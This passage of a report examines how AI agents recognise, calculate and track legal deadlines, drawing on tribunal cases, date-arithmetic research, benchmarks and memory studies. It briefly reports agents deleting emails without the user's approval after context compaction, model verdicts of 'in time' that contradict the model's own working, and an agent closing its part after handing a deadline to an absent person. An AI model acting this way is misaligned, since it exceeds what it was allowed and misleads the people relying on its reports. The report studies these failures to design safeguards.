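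Mr Haque claimed on 18 October. If only the one-month rule had applied, his deadline would have been 22 September. In *Luton Borough Council v Haque* (2018), the Employment Appeal Tribunal settled the question by applying the two rules in sequence, so the claim was in time, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains. The two readings of the rules gave deadlines four weeks apart, although neither contained an arithmetical mistake.

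In *C Raison v DF Capital Bank Ltd & Ors* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that Acas conciliation extends the time limit for a claim only by the days after the limit starts to run, because a limit that hasn't started can't be paused. Ms Raison contacted Acas on 13 February 2023, her employment ended on 17 February, and she received her certificate on 28 February. Without any extension, her deadline was 16 May, according to the first decision in the case, the Employment Tribunal's *Ms C Raison v DF Capital Bank Limited Others*. Adding all 15 days of conciliation would have moved it to 31 May, but the appeal tribunal added only the 11 days after her employment ended, which made it 27 May. She claimed on 30 May, three days late.

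Even that calculation may be wrong by a day. The law firm Baker McKenzie argues in *Correctly calculating employment tribunal time limits remains elusive* (2025) that the tribunal should have included the day of dismissal. The 17th would then be both the first day of the three months and a day of conciliation, so the extension would be 12 days and the limit 28 May. Ms Raison would still have been late.

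Lower tribunals had disagreed for years about whether conciliation before a dismissal extends the limit. The first judge to hear Ms Raison's case thought that her lawyers could reasonably have been unsure, and should therefore have filed by 27 May. An agent that finds two defensible dates should likewise work to the earlier one.

The judgment is also a good test of date extraction, because its opening summary gives the date Ms Raison contacted Acas as 11 February, while the main text gives 13 February. Under the tribunal's method, neither date extended the time limit, but in another case the discrepancy could have moved the deadline by two days.

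The rules have since changed. Ellis Jones' *ACAS Early Conciliation Now 12 Weeks, tribunal deadlines extended* reports that since December 2025 conciliation can last 12 weeks instead of six. Most three-month limits have become six months if they start on or after 1 October 2026. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, breach of contract claims in Scotland switched later, on 9 November. Someone whose job ended on 30 September 2026 has until 29 December to claim, or longer with conciliation, while a colleague who left a day later has until 31 March 2027. The code therefore needs every version of a rule, with the dates it covers, and must choose the version by the date of the start event.

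### Formal rules for dates

Adding a month to a date is ambiguous when the next month has no day with the same number. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) compares how common software handles this. Java's standard date library rounds down to the last day of the month without warning, so 31 January 2023 plus one month is 28 February. The `date` command on many Linux systems gives 3 March for the same calculation but 1 March for 1 February plus one month, so an event that happens a day later can have an earlier due date. Python's standard library doesn't add months, and a popular add-on rounds down.

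Spreadsheet date functions can be inconsistent with each other. One adds 18 years to 29 February 2004 and gives 28 February 2022, while another counts only 17 full years between those dates.

Monat and colleagues define the calculation precisely:

due date = round(start date + years + months) + days

The first step may produce a date that doesn't exist, such as 31 April. The rounding step then moves it down to 30 April, moves it up to 1 May, or stops with an error. The calculation adds days last because adding days is never ambiguous. The researchers used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a later start never produces an earlier due date, whether dates are rounded up or down.

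Even with rounding down, adding months one at a time can give a different date from adding them all at once. One month after 31 March is 30 April, and one month after that is 30 May, but two months after 31 March is 31 May. The result of the British formula can also depend on whether you add the three months or take off the day first. For a job that ended on 30 November 2025, adding the months first gives 30 February, which rounds down to the 28th, and taking off a day leaves 27 February. Taking off the day first gives 29 November, and adding three months gives 29 February, which rounds down to the 28th. A lawyer has to tell the programmer which order the law requires.

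The researchers built their method into Catala, a programming language for legislation. If a calculation needs rounding and the program doesn't specify a direction, Catala stops with an error. They chose this because the direction can decide whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, which makes it a legal rule. French civil procedure law, for example, rounds deadlines down. A programmer can set the direction for part of a program and should give a legal reason for it.

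They also wrote a tool that looks for inputs where rounding up and rounding down would make a program give different results. In a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules, about 20,000 lines long including the text of the law, the tool found two ambiguous calculations. It found 16 more after the researchers extracted some of the durations by hand, although ten could arise only with dates before 2023. Age checks were ambiguous for people born on 29 February. The researchers rounded up and tried to ask the responsible agencies what the rule should be.

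The method works in whole days, so the GDPR's 72-hour deadline would need separate code. Heydari and Leowald adopt the method's rounding rules in the formal language that their proposed training reward is based on.

An agent should calculate the deadline itself even when a court supplies the date. Monat and colleagues recount *Bowles v. Russell*, a 2007 US case in which a court had given a man 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. He filed after day 14 but within the 17 days, and lost his appeal because it was late.

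### Letting a model read and code count

A company could instead ask a language model for the deadline. In *Time as Structure*, published in August 2026, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han compared that approach with one in which a model reads the text and code calculates the date. They gave both methods a British employment judgment and the relevant section of the statute.

In the split method, the model turns the judgment into a *temporal dependency graph*. Each node is a fact, usually with a date, and each link relates two facts. An "additive" link means one date is another date plus a stated period, while an "ordering" link means only that one came first. The code can calculate dates only from additive links. These links keep the period in the document's own units, such as "3 months", so if somebody corrects a date, every date that depends on it changes correctly.

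The same process extracts the period and the start event from the statute. A person confirms the counting convention once per statute. A deterministic engine, which is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input, then takes four steps.

1. It looks in the graph for the fact that matches the statute's start event.
2. If it finds no match, or several with different dates, it abstains and gives the reason.
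3. Otherwise it counts the period and applies the conciliation pause.
4. It returns the deadline with the start event, the rule and the intermediate dates.

In the direct method, a model reads everything and gives a single reply with the deadline, a verdict of "in time" or "late", and its working. The researchers first removed every sentence that revealed the answer, but they couldn't hide who had appealed, which is a clue to how the first tribunal ruled.

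They began with six judgments from 2025 and 2026, one of which they tested under two statutes, making seven rulings.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Exact deadlines | Average error in the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, given facts that people had checked | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
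| Gemma 4 E4B, a small model run locally | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |

The researchers checked the engine only against deadlines that the judges had stated, but checked the models against every deadline that could be calculated. The engine failed once, on a judgment that didn't mention the conciliation dates. The engine also had a large advantage, because the models had to find the facts for themselves.

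A more worrying error appeared in six of the 21 replies from the three GPT models. The working showed that the claim was late, but the verdict was that it was in time. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, made this error twice. The reply format put the verdict before the arithmetic, which may have caused the error. Software that copied only the verdict into an obligation record would mislead its owner into thinking there was still time.

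Asking a model the same thing in several ways is not a reliable way to check its answer. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 six related questions about each of seven cases. When they asked the questions separately, it contradicted itself on four cases. When they asked all six together, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four.

The researchers then ran the split method without human help, using two models as readers and two versions of each judgment, for a total of 28 runs. The engine gave an answer in 14 runs and abstained in the other 14. Twelve answers had the right verdict, but only nine of those also had the right number of days. In one of the remaining three, the reader had mistaken an internal grievance for the tribunal claim and chosen the wrong start date, but the verdict happened to be right.

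A larger test used 427 cases, made by moving the start date in each original case one day at a time across the legal limit. Code calculated the correct answers. Gemma 4 E4B was the reader in the split method and also answered directly.

| Measure | Split method | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on the 286 cases that both answered | 90.2% | 61.2% |
| Correct, on all 427, with abstentions counted as errors | 60.4% | 64.6% |

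Which row matters more depends on what happens after an abstention. If nobody looks at the case, an abstention is as bad as a wrong answer, and the split method has no advantage. If a person takes over, the company gets a more reliable answer in two thirds of cases and works out the rest by hand.

The engine abstained on easy cases as well as hard ones. Gemma's direct answers were right on 71.6% of the cases where the engine abstained, a higher share than on the cases the engine answered. The engine usually abstained because it couldn't match terms, for example when the statute used "effective date of termination" and the reader had labelled the same event "dismissal". By the study's counts, a company that used the engine's answer where there was one and Gemma's direct answer everywhere else would have been right about 84% of the time. That seems a reason to show Gemma's answer, as a suggestion,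 to the person who takes over when the engine abstains.

The 427 cases are variations on only seven rulings, so the percentages could be quite different on other judgments. The code that calculated the correct answers was also the engine under test, so the experiment couldn't detect whether that code misread a statute. Only Gemma and an older small model, Llama 3.1 8B, were given the larger test. Newer models have overtaken all five in the study, and the best would probably do much better at answering directly. The split method still has a practical advantage, because somebody who doubts a date can see which start event and rule produced it.

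### Choosing the start event

The split method was right on 98.3% of the generated cases when the reader had found the correct start date, but on only about half when the reader had found the wrong one.

Contracts were harder to read correctly. Zhyrko and colleagues ran a language model and an older rule-based program on 41 contracts. One person checked all 19 links that the engine could have used in a calculation, and only four were correct. Nearly all the periods were internally consistent, and the researchers conclude that the main difficulty is choosing the event that starts a period.

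The detailed results are a little less clear-cut than that conclusion. The checker labelled only one of the 15 bad links "wrong anchor", meaning a real period attached to the wrong event. That link counted 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the agreement's entry into force. The checker labelled the other 14 "spurious". Many of these joined a date to an unrelated period, such as 30 days from a different clause. A company that relied on any of the 15 would have had a correctly calculated deadline with no basis in the contract.

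All four correct links came from clauses that stated the period and its start together, such as "within one month after the entry into force". Many contracts define the start event in a different clause from the period, so it is safer for a person to find the start event when the company signs the contract and enter it in the trigger register. When the vendor's price notice arrives, the agent only has to look up that the 30 days run from receipt.

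Counting from the date at the top of a letter is an especially easy mistake to make. In a small trial of the researchers' tool, a legal professional reviewed its output for three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 extracted entries were correct, but six relevant dates were missing. The tool had also counted one deadline from the date of a decision, when the legal period began on the day the person was notified.

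**Some start events depend on a legal judgement.** In one of the tribunal cases, the limit ran from the end of a continuing course of conduct, and all four models chose a date 206 days from the tribunal's. The appeal court had said the tribunal's choice was open to it, which suggests that another tribunal could have chosen differently. More accurate reading wouldn't remove that doubt. When the engine finds several plausible start events, it shows a person each one with the resulting deadline and lets them choose.

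The charger company's agent can do the same with the supplier's two emails. If the first arrived at 10:05 on Friday and a regulator later decides it was enough to make the company aware, the 72 hours end at 11:00 on Monday. If only the second was enough, they end at 18:00 that day. Until it is clear which email started the 72 hours, the agent should record the earlier time as provisional and show the privacy officer both times.

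## Keeping track of the deadline until the duty is met

By Friday evening, the charger company's agent has recognised the supplier's warning and worked out that a breach report may be due at 11:00 on Monday. The company can still miss the deadline, because somebody has to act on the warning over the weekend while the agent handles hundreds of other messages.

### How a recognised deadline gets lost

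An agent can lose track of a deadline when its session ends, because a language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless other software saves it and loads it again. If the agent works out the due date, asks the supplier a question and stops before the date is saved, its next session starts without that date.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, so software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary, a process called *compaction*. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent software now does this routinely, and well before the context is full. User complaints about its effects, collected in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), include coding agents that stopped following standing instructions after compaction, redid finished work, and acted on plans that were still awaiting approval.

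Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with an inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for their approval before deleting any. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

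The researchers then planted standing instructions in long histories of chat, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. GPT-5.4-mini, the best summariser, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. A deadline differs from an instruction to wait, and a summary might be more likely to keep it. But a breach report due Monday is also a side matter for an agent processing refunds, so a summary could still leave it out.

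Storing the instructions outside the conversation worked. A separate component copied them out and added them back after each summary, which kept over 90% of them without any change to the model or the summariser. Asking the summariser to look out for such instructions helped much less, and it still lost more than 60% of them in the chat histories.

The agent may also pass the deadline to someone who never takes responsibility for it. For example, it might email a privacy officer who has left for the weekend, then mark its own part as done. Twitter lost several days this way, though no AI was involved.

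Finally, a later message can change the facts and make the due date wrong. The supplier may confirm the breach, withdraw the warning, or mention that it told someone at the company two days earlier.

### Prospective memory

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something at a future time or when a particular cue appears. It differs from recalling facts. A person can know that a pill is due at nine and still forget to take it then.

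The most direct test of this in agents is *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026), which adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study memory in older people. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday actions, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. The menu of tasks includes decoys.

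The week has 81 scored tasks. Some are due at a set time, and others when something happens, such as a slot opening at a clinic. Fifteen depend on information that the agent sees only if it checks a hidden channel, such as email, a calendar or a bank balance. Seven carry over to a later day, and 11 updates cancel, replace or reschedule a task.

The score combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

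TP is the number of tasks the agent did when they were due, FP the number of times it did something that wasn't due, and FN the number of due tasks it failed to do. An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks on time and 20 times did something that wasn't due would score 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. In their detailed results, the highest of the 64 scores was 79.1%, achieved by GPT-5.4 in a set-up where the agent could switch on a periodic reminder. The average of all eight models in that set-up was 65.1%. In the abstract, they give 65.1% as the best result and attribute it to an agent using GPT-5.4.

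The table gives averages over the eight models for seven of the set-ups. The hidden-channel figures for the first, second and fourth rows follow from the results for individual channels.

| Set-up | F1 | Hidden-channel tasks done | Carried-over tasks done | Updated tasks done | False alarms (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 3.3% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 1.7% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
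| Optional reminder | 65.1% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| Automatic reminder every hour | 56.6% | 10.8% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 422 |
| Automatic reminder every half hour | 57.8% | 15.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |
| Three assistant agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 |
| Three assistant agents, majority vote | 37.2% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 38.9% | 655 |

The best single-agent result on hidden-channel tasks was 19 successes in 120 attempts (15.8%). The majority vote did slightly better but raised more than three times as many false alarms as an agent with no aid. Tasks that depended on checking email were among the hardest, and no set-up succeeded at them more than once in what appear to have been 16 attempts.

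A company can't choose a set-up on F1 alone, because F1 gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm. Missing a breach report is far worse than checking the supplier's thread once too often, which is a reason to prefer the half-hourly reminder. But the false alarms in PM-Bench were actions rather than checks, and an agent that acts at the wrong moment might send a regulator a half-finished report. It would be safer to let reminders prompt only a check, and to have a person approve the report.

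The to-do list reduced false alarms, but agents that used it completed four fewer of the 56 carried-over tasks. That difference may be due to chance, but the list's design is also a plausible cause. The model rewrote the list at every step and could keep no more than five items, too few for a company with six open deadlines.

### A memory built for pending tasks

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes PRO-MEMORY, a framework that keeps each pending intention as a separate record. Each record contains the goal, any condition for acting, whether the task is a one-off, and links to the source messages. The record stays until something resolves it, even if nobody mentions the task again.

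When a new message arrives, the model picks out the records the message might affect and rereads the linked messages. For each record, it then decides whether to act, wait or look something up, or whether the goal has already been achieved or withdrawn. Suppose a user asks the agent to share some slides once they are approved. A message about revisions is related to that request, but the agent should wait for the approval notice before sharing the slides.

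| Memory system | Average F1 on PM-Bench, five models |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Best rival system | 69% |
| PRO-MEMORY | 73% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 57% of tasks altogether without a memory system and 25% with one. A company that missed a quarter of its deadlines would still be in serious trouble.

PRO-MEMORY's advantage over the strongest rival is less certain. The rival scored slightly higher on one of the five models, GLM-4.7. With the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY also used an optional component that the rivals did not have, which learns from the benchmark's own marking of earlier days. In repeated runs on three models, PRO-MEMORY's lead over the strongest rival averaged 3.9 points with that component and 1.9 without it.

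Bei and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they deleted pending intentions at each new event, the score fell by only about two points on the two Claude models, perhaps because the model could still read the earlier steps. When they replaced the linked messages with the most recent ones, the score on Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 8.5 points and the false-alarm rate more than doubled. An agent therefore seems to need the original wording to judge whether something is due.

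PRO-MEMORY drops a one-off task as soon as the agent issues the action, which would be wrong for legal deadlines. Bei and colleagues point out that this doesn't verify that the user's goal has been achieved. For example, a breach report can bounce or sit unsubmitted in a web form.

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) did test recent models, but on a broader problem, in which an agent takes over somebody's job for a simulated working day, including promises already made and requests already waiting. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. These are not rates of missed deadlines, because most of the difficulty lay in judging what the agent was entitled to decide, promise or share. They do suggest that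 one successful trial is weak evidence of reliability, which matters because a company gets only one attempt at each deadline.

### Agents and elapsed time

An agent that tracks deadlines also has to notice that time has passed, but a language model has no internal clock and can infer the time only from its input.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models take account of the time between messages. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a related question. The researchers varied the gap before that question, for example from about three seconds to three minutes or three hours in a stock-market conversation. People then judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it already had.

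Random guessing would score 50% on the 3,016 cases where people clearly agreed. The best of the 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Telling the models how much time had passed added at most four points, so calculating the gap was not the main difficulty. The models mostly didn't use the time information they were given, and the written reasoning of the Qwen3 models included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

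A general instruction to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few models, including o3 and o4-mini. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the response that people chose from each pair, was more effective. All five small open models trained this way improved greatly on scenarios that weren't in the training data. Nobody appears to have repeated this with larger models or with legal deadlines.

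Displaying the time can help when a deadline is close. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when each message also showed the time left. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so they were able to negotiate.

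Only five of the ten model configurations improved by a statistically significant amount, and the result also depended on the wording. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a repeated message to act urgently worked better than the countdown, while repeating the original time limit did little. An agent's reminder should therefore probably state the next step as well as the hours left.

The newest models differ widely in how closely they keep to a requested working time. In October 2026, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents that were told to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

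The researchers also asked the agents how long a finished run had taken. Their estimates were fairly close when they could see timestamps. Without any time cues, Astra and Fable were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.6, and Sol by 5.4. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, all three were almost exactly right. A company should therefore give its agent a clock, but can't assume that the agent will act on the time it shows. None of these experiments tested whether an agent remembers what it learned several days earlier.

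### The obligation record

The obligation record should be in an ordinary database, outside the model's context. The agent can read it and add to it, but the record doesn't depend on the agent remembering anything. On Friday morning, after the supplier's first email, it might look like this:

```
duty:               GDPR Article 33, report to the authority
state:              suspected
evidence:           "unusual access" (supplier's email)
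missing:            did anyone obtain personal data?
start event:        company aware of a breach
provisional start:  Fri 4 Dec 2026, 10:05 CET
due:                Mon 7 Dec 2026, 11:00 CET
owner:              none; privacy officer asked at 10:10
next check:         Fri 4 Dec 2026, 11:10 CET
```

Each record is in one of five states.

| State | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | The message meets the core element of the test, but another element is missing | The missing fact, or a person's decision |
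| Running | The message meets every element and the clock has started | Proof of the required act, or a pause that the law allows |
| Paused | A legal rule has stopped the clock | The event that restarts it |
| Met | The company has done the required act and has proof | A named person confirms that nothing else is owed |
| Closed | Nothing remains to be done, or a person has recorded why no duty arose | A new message that changes the facts |

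A suspected deadline gets the same reminders as a running one, counted from the provisional start. Otherwise the 72 hours could run out while everyone waited for the supplier's answer.

**Paused** is the state most open to misuse. Many ticketing systems stop their timers while a ticket is waiting for a reply, but a legal deadline doesn't stop because a supplier is slow. The conciliation period for British employment claims does pause the deadline, but the certificate that ends it is another incoming message that somebody has to recognise. A paused record should therefore name the event that will restart the clock and a date for checking whether it has happened.

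**Met** and **closed** are separate states because the company may have more to do after it performs the required act. A copy of an outgoing email shows that the company tried to report the breach, but it takes the authority's acknowledgement to show that the report arrived. If the company promised further details, the record stays at "met" until it has sent them. A missed deadline doesn't close the record either, because the company still owes the report and, under the GDPR, must also explain the delay.

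The agent can open a record, add evidence and change "suspected" to "running", but only a person should be able to pause or close one. Ordinary code can enforce such limits. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that blocks any action that would break a rule about the order of an agent's actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. In simulated customer service, the software raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%. The same kind of rule could stop the agent from closing a ticket while its obligation record is open, but it can't make anyone send the report by Monday.

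The experiments by Wang and colleagues support keeping the record outside the context, and those on PRO-MEMORY support linking it to the original messages. The five states and the limits on who can change them rest on engineering judgement, and no study appears to have tested them.

### Reminders that don't depend on the agent

A *scheduler* is a small conventional program that runs at fixed intervals. It reads the records and starts whatever is due, including new sessions of the agent.

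```
every 5 minutes:
    for each record that is not closed:
        if it has no owner and a reminder is due:
            ask the next person on the list to accept it
        if a check is due:
            start an agent session with the record,
            its evidence and the current time
        if the due date is near and the state is
                "suspected" or "running":
            warn the owner and the owner's deputy
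    tell the monitor that this round is complete
```

The agent can then crash, reach a usage limit or change to a newer model over the weekend without stopping the reminders.

The automatic reminders in PM-Bench are the closest thing to a test of this arrangement. Reminders every half hour raised success on hidden-channel tasks from 3.3% to 15.8%, which is still very low. But they apparently only listed channels worth checking. The scheduler can name the duty and the due date, fetch the supplier's latest emails and give the agent a single question to answer, such as whether the supplier has confirmed that someone took the data. That should work much better because the agent no longer has to remember to look, though nobody seems to have measured how much better.

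A handover is complete only when a named person accepts it. At 10:10 on Friday, the scheduler might ask the privacy officer to take on the breach report. If nobody accepts, it might add the deputy an hour later and telephone the head of legal at one o'clock, so that someone is responsible for the deadline before the weekend. The vendor's price notice has 30 days left, so one reminder a day is enough.

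Accepting should require a deliberate act, such as logging in and confirming the due date. A read receipt or an out-of-office reply doesn't count. A reply of "Thanks, I'll take care of this" from the privacy officer's own AI assistant doesn't count either, because the two agents would then each record that the other side was handling the matter.

Once someone accepts the deadline, the requests to take it on stop, but warnings about the due date continue until the record is marked "met", because the new owner can forget too. If the owner goes on leave, the record stays with them until someone else accepts it.

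**The scheduler can also fail.** If it stops on Friday night, no reminders arrive, and the privacy officer cannot tell the failure from a quiet weekend. The scheduler should therefore send a signal after every round of checks to a separate monitor on a different server, which should telephone someone if no signal arrives for 15 minutes. Engineers have long used such alarms, called dead man's switches, for backups and other unattended jobs. A person should also get an alert if the scheduler starts an agent session and no result appears within ten minutes.

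Confirmed handovers and alarms for missing signals are well established in other kinds of work, but none of the studies described here tested them with agents. The intervals are guesses that a company would have to adjust. If they are too short, the privacy officer may start accepting records without reading them.

### When a later message changes the record

Agents handle changed plans poorly. No set-up in PM-Bench completed half of the updated tasks. In one run, a one-off task had moved to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. The agent checked the clock and took the medicine but missed the rescheduled task. In an example from Bei and colleagues, a user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. Two rival memory systems kept the call on file, and one of them later suggested making it.

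The agent should therefore compare every new message with the trigger register and with the open records that share the message's sender, order number or subject. For each possible match, the agent rereads the original passages and the new one, then marks the elements again. It keeps the old values in the record so that anyone can see why a date moved.

Suppose the supplier writes again on Saturday morning: "As I told your account manager by phone at half past three on Wednesday, someone has downloaded the customer table." If that call was enough to make the company aware of the breach, the 72 hours end at 16:00 on Saturday, two days earlier than the record shows. The scheduler should act on the new time at once and alert the owner, even though nobody has yet asked the account manager whether the call took place.

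The agent needs a person's approval before it acts on a message that would postpone the due date or remove the duty. If the supplier writes that the unusual access was only an engineer working from a hotel, the agent can attach the explanation and propose closing the record, but the reminders continue until the privacy officer agrees. Wrongly bringing a deadline forward makes someone work over a weekend unnecessarily, whereas the company may not find out about a wrongly cancelled deadline until the regulator asks.

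## What to do when it is unclear whether the deadline has started

By midday on Friday, the supplier still hasn't told the charger company whether anyone obtained customer data, and nobody has decided whether four complaints about heat point to a defect. Both reporting deadlines may already be running. The company may miss them if it waits until it is certain, but reporting every odd message would waste its own time and the regulators'.

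### Doubts about facts, law and time

A company may be unsure whether the reported facts are true, whether they meet the legal test, or when the deadline started to run. Each question requires different work, often by a different person.

The doubt about the supplier's "unusual access" is factual. Either an outsider or an engineer opened the customer table, and the supplier's access logs would probably show which. An agent can do much of the work of finding out, which is mostly requesting records and comparing them.

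In the burned table case, the doubt is mainly about law. Even if the four complaints are completely accurate, someone has to judge whether they reasonably support the conclusion that the charger has a defect, and two careful product safety managers could disagree. Another similar complaint might not settle the question, but a laboratory test that found an overheating part would.

A company may still be unsure when a deadline started after it has settled the facts and the law. Once the supplier confirms that an outsider downloaded the customer table, the breach is not in dispute, but the 72 hours could run from the supplier's first email or its second. Similarly, staff had closed three complaints about heat from the chargers as refunds before Friday's complaint arrived. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a firm as knowing what it would have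 learned by taking due care over complaints, so it might decide that the company should have known enough after the third.

The obligation record should have a separate field for each doubt. Otherwise, a supplier's reply that establishes what happened on its servers can make the whole record look settled, even though nobody has decided which email started the deadline.

### How long a company may investigate

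The EDPB's guidelines allow a company to investigate briefly after an alert about a possible data breach. During that investigation, the company may not yet count as aware of a breach. In one example, a man tells a company that he has received an email that impersonates it and contains details of his real dealings with it. The company investigates briefly, finds an intruder in its network and evidence of access to personal data, and counts as aware from then on.

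The EDPB's guidelines expect most companies to finish investigating an alert soon after it arrives, and allow longer only in exceptional cases. Mauricio Tavares asked in the EDPB's consultation whether a "short" investigation meant a day, a week or a month, but the final text gives no number. The Dutch regulator counted Booking.com's deadline from the day of a hotel's second email, before the security team had investigated anything, so a company would be unwise to count on more than a day.

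The company may use the investigation only to establish with reasonable certainty whether a breach took place. It doesn't get extra time to work out how much harm the breach could do. JD Supra bases this warning on separate EDPB guidelines on examples of breaches, which allow the full risk assessment to happen in parallel with the notification. Once the supplier confirms the download, the company can't spend three days assessing the risk before it starts counting the deadline.

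The American rule on consumer products allows a firm up to ten days to investigate information that isn't clearly reportable, or longer if the firm can show that a longer period is reasonable. Weekends and holidays don't count. If the charger company's product safety manager receives the four complaints on Friday 4 December and the count starts on Monday, the ten days end on Friday 18 December.

The company can't treat those ten days as an extension. If a laboratory test on Wednesday 9 December shows that the charger overheats, the company has reportable information and its 24 hours to report start that day. If the company does nothing for ten days, the Commission will assume that it has received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have found. The rule is stricter if a defect may have caused a death or a grievous injury, such as a severe burn. The company must then report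 unless it has investigated and determined that the information isn't reportable.

A company whose agent forwards complaints within a minute would also struggle to justify taking the five working days that the Commission normally allows for information to reach the person responsible.

### Reporting in stages

Both laws allow a company to report before it is certain and correct the report later. An initial report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers the product, its manufacturer, the possible defect, the risk of injury and the name of the person reporting, as far as the company reasonably has this information. The company can report by telephone if it confirms the report in writing within 48 hours. It then files a full report with the number of units sold, the complaints and any planned repair or refund, and must correct that report as it learns more.

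The Commission's staff may decide at that stage that there is no substantial hazard and tell the firm it has done enough. New evidence of a hazard would create a new duty to report. The rule urges firms to report if they are in doubt about whether a defect exists or could create a substantial hazard.

Under the GDPR, a company can send what it knows within 72 hours and supply the rest in phases, explaining any delay. If it later finds that no breach occurred, it tells the authority. The EDPB's guidelines state that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

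The charger company's first notice could be short: "On 4 December a supplier told us about unusual access to a database of our customers' names and addresses. We have not yet established whether anyone obtained the data. We will send an update by 9 December." The first two sentences are true whatever the investigation finds. If the authority's form has a field for when the company became aware, the company can give the times of both emails and explain the doubt.

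*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for laws on AI incidents. Where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the developer would have to send only a simple notice at first, then a fuller account once the incident was over or when officials asked for it.

### When a person should review a message

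A company can't have a person study every message that might start a deadline, so it needs a threshold for review. Let *p* be the chance that a message does start a deadline, *L* the loss if it does and the company misses it, and *c* the cost of having a person review the message.

Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the company pays c and loses nothing more, assuming that the reviewer always recognises a trigger and the company then meets the deadline. The review is worthwhile if

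p·L > c, which is the same as p > c / L

Suppose that a 15-minute review costs $15 and a missed deadline costs $20,000. The threshold for review is then 15 / 20,000 = 0.075%, or about one message in 1,333. That is much lower than most people would choose by instinct. A reviewer who found one trigger in a thousand messages would probably think the system was broken, but those reviews would cost $15,000 and save $20,000.

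The sample inbox of 10,000 messages that illustrated the training weights shows what this means in practice. It held 100 true triggers.

| Kind of message | Messages | Chance of a trigger | Cost of reviewing all | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report of fire or injury | 40 | 90% | $600 | $720,000 |
| Heat, smell or scorch mark | 200 | 20% | $3,000 | $800,000 |
| Vague fault | 1,000 | 2% | $15,000 | $400,000 |
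| Everything else | 8,760 | 0.046% | $131,400 | $80,000 |

A person should therefore read the first three kinds, which contain 96 of the 100 triggers, and leave the rest to the agent.

It is optimistic to assume that review always works. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the triggers they see, the condition becomes p > c / (r·L). With r at one half, the threshold doubles, but only to 0.15%, and the company should still review the same three kinds of message. However, it would miss half of the triggers in the messages it reviews.

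The estimate of L matters more. If a missed deadline costs $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.0075%, and reading all 10,000 messages becomes worthwhile. Each register entry therefore needs its own L. Using the contract, the company can estimate the loss from the vendor's price notice fairly closely. It can't do that for a charger that might set fire to a house, and some people would object to putting a price on that risk at all. A company can respect that objection by having a person review every message that mentions fire or injury, whatever the formula gives.

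The formula also needs a real probability, which a model trained to weight misses more heavily doesn't provide. If *m* is the model's output and *w* the weight on misses, the estimated chance is

p = m / (m + w·(1 − m))

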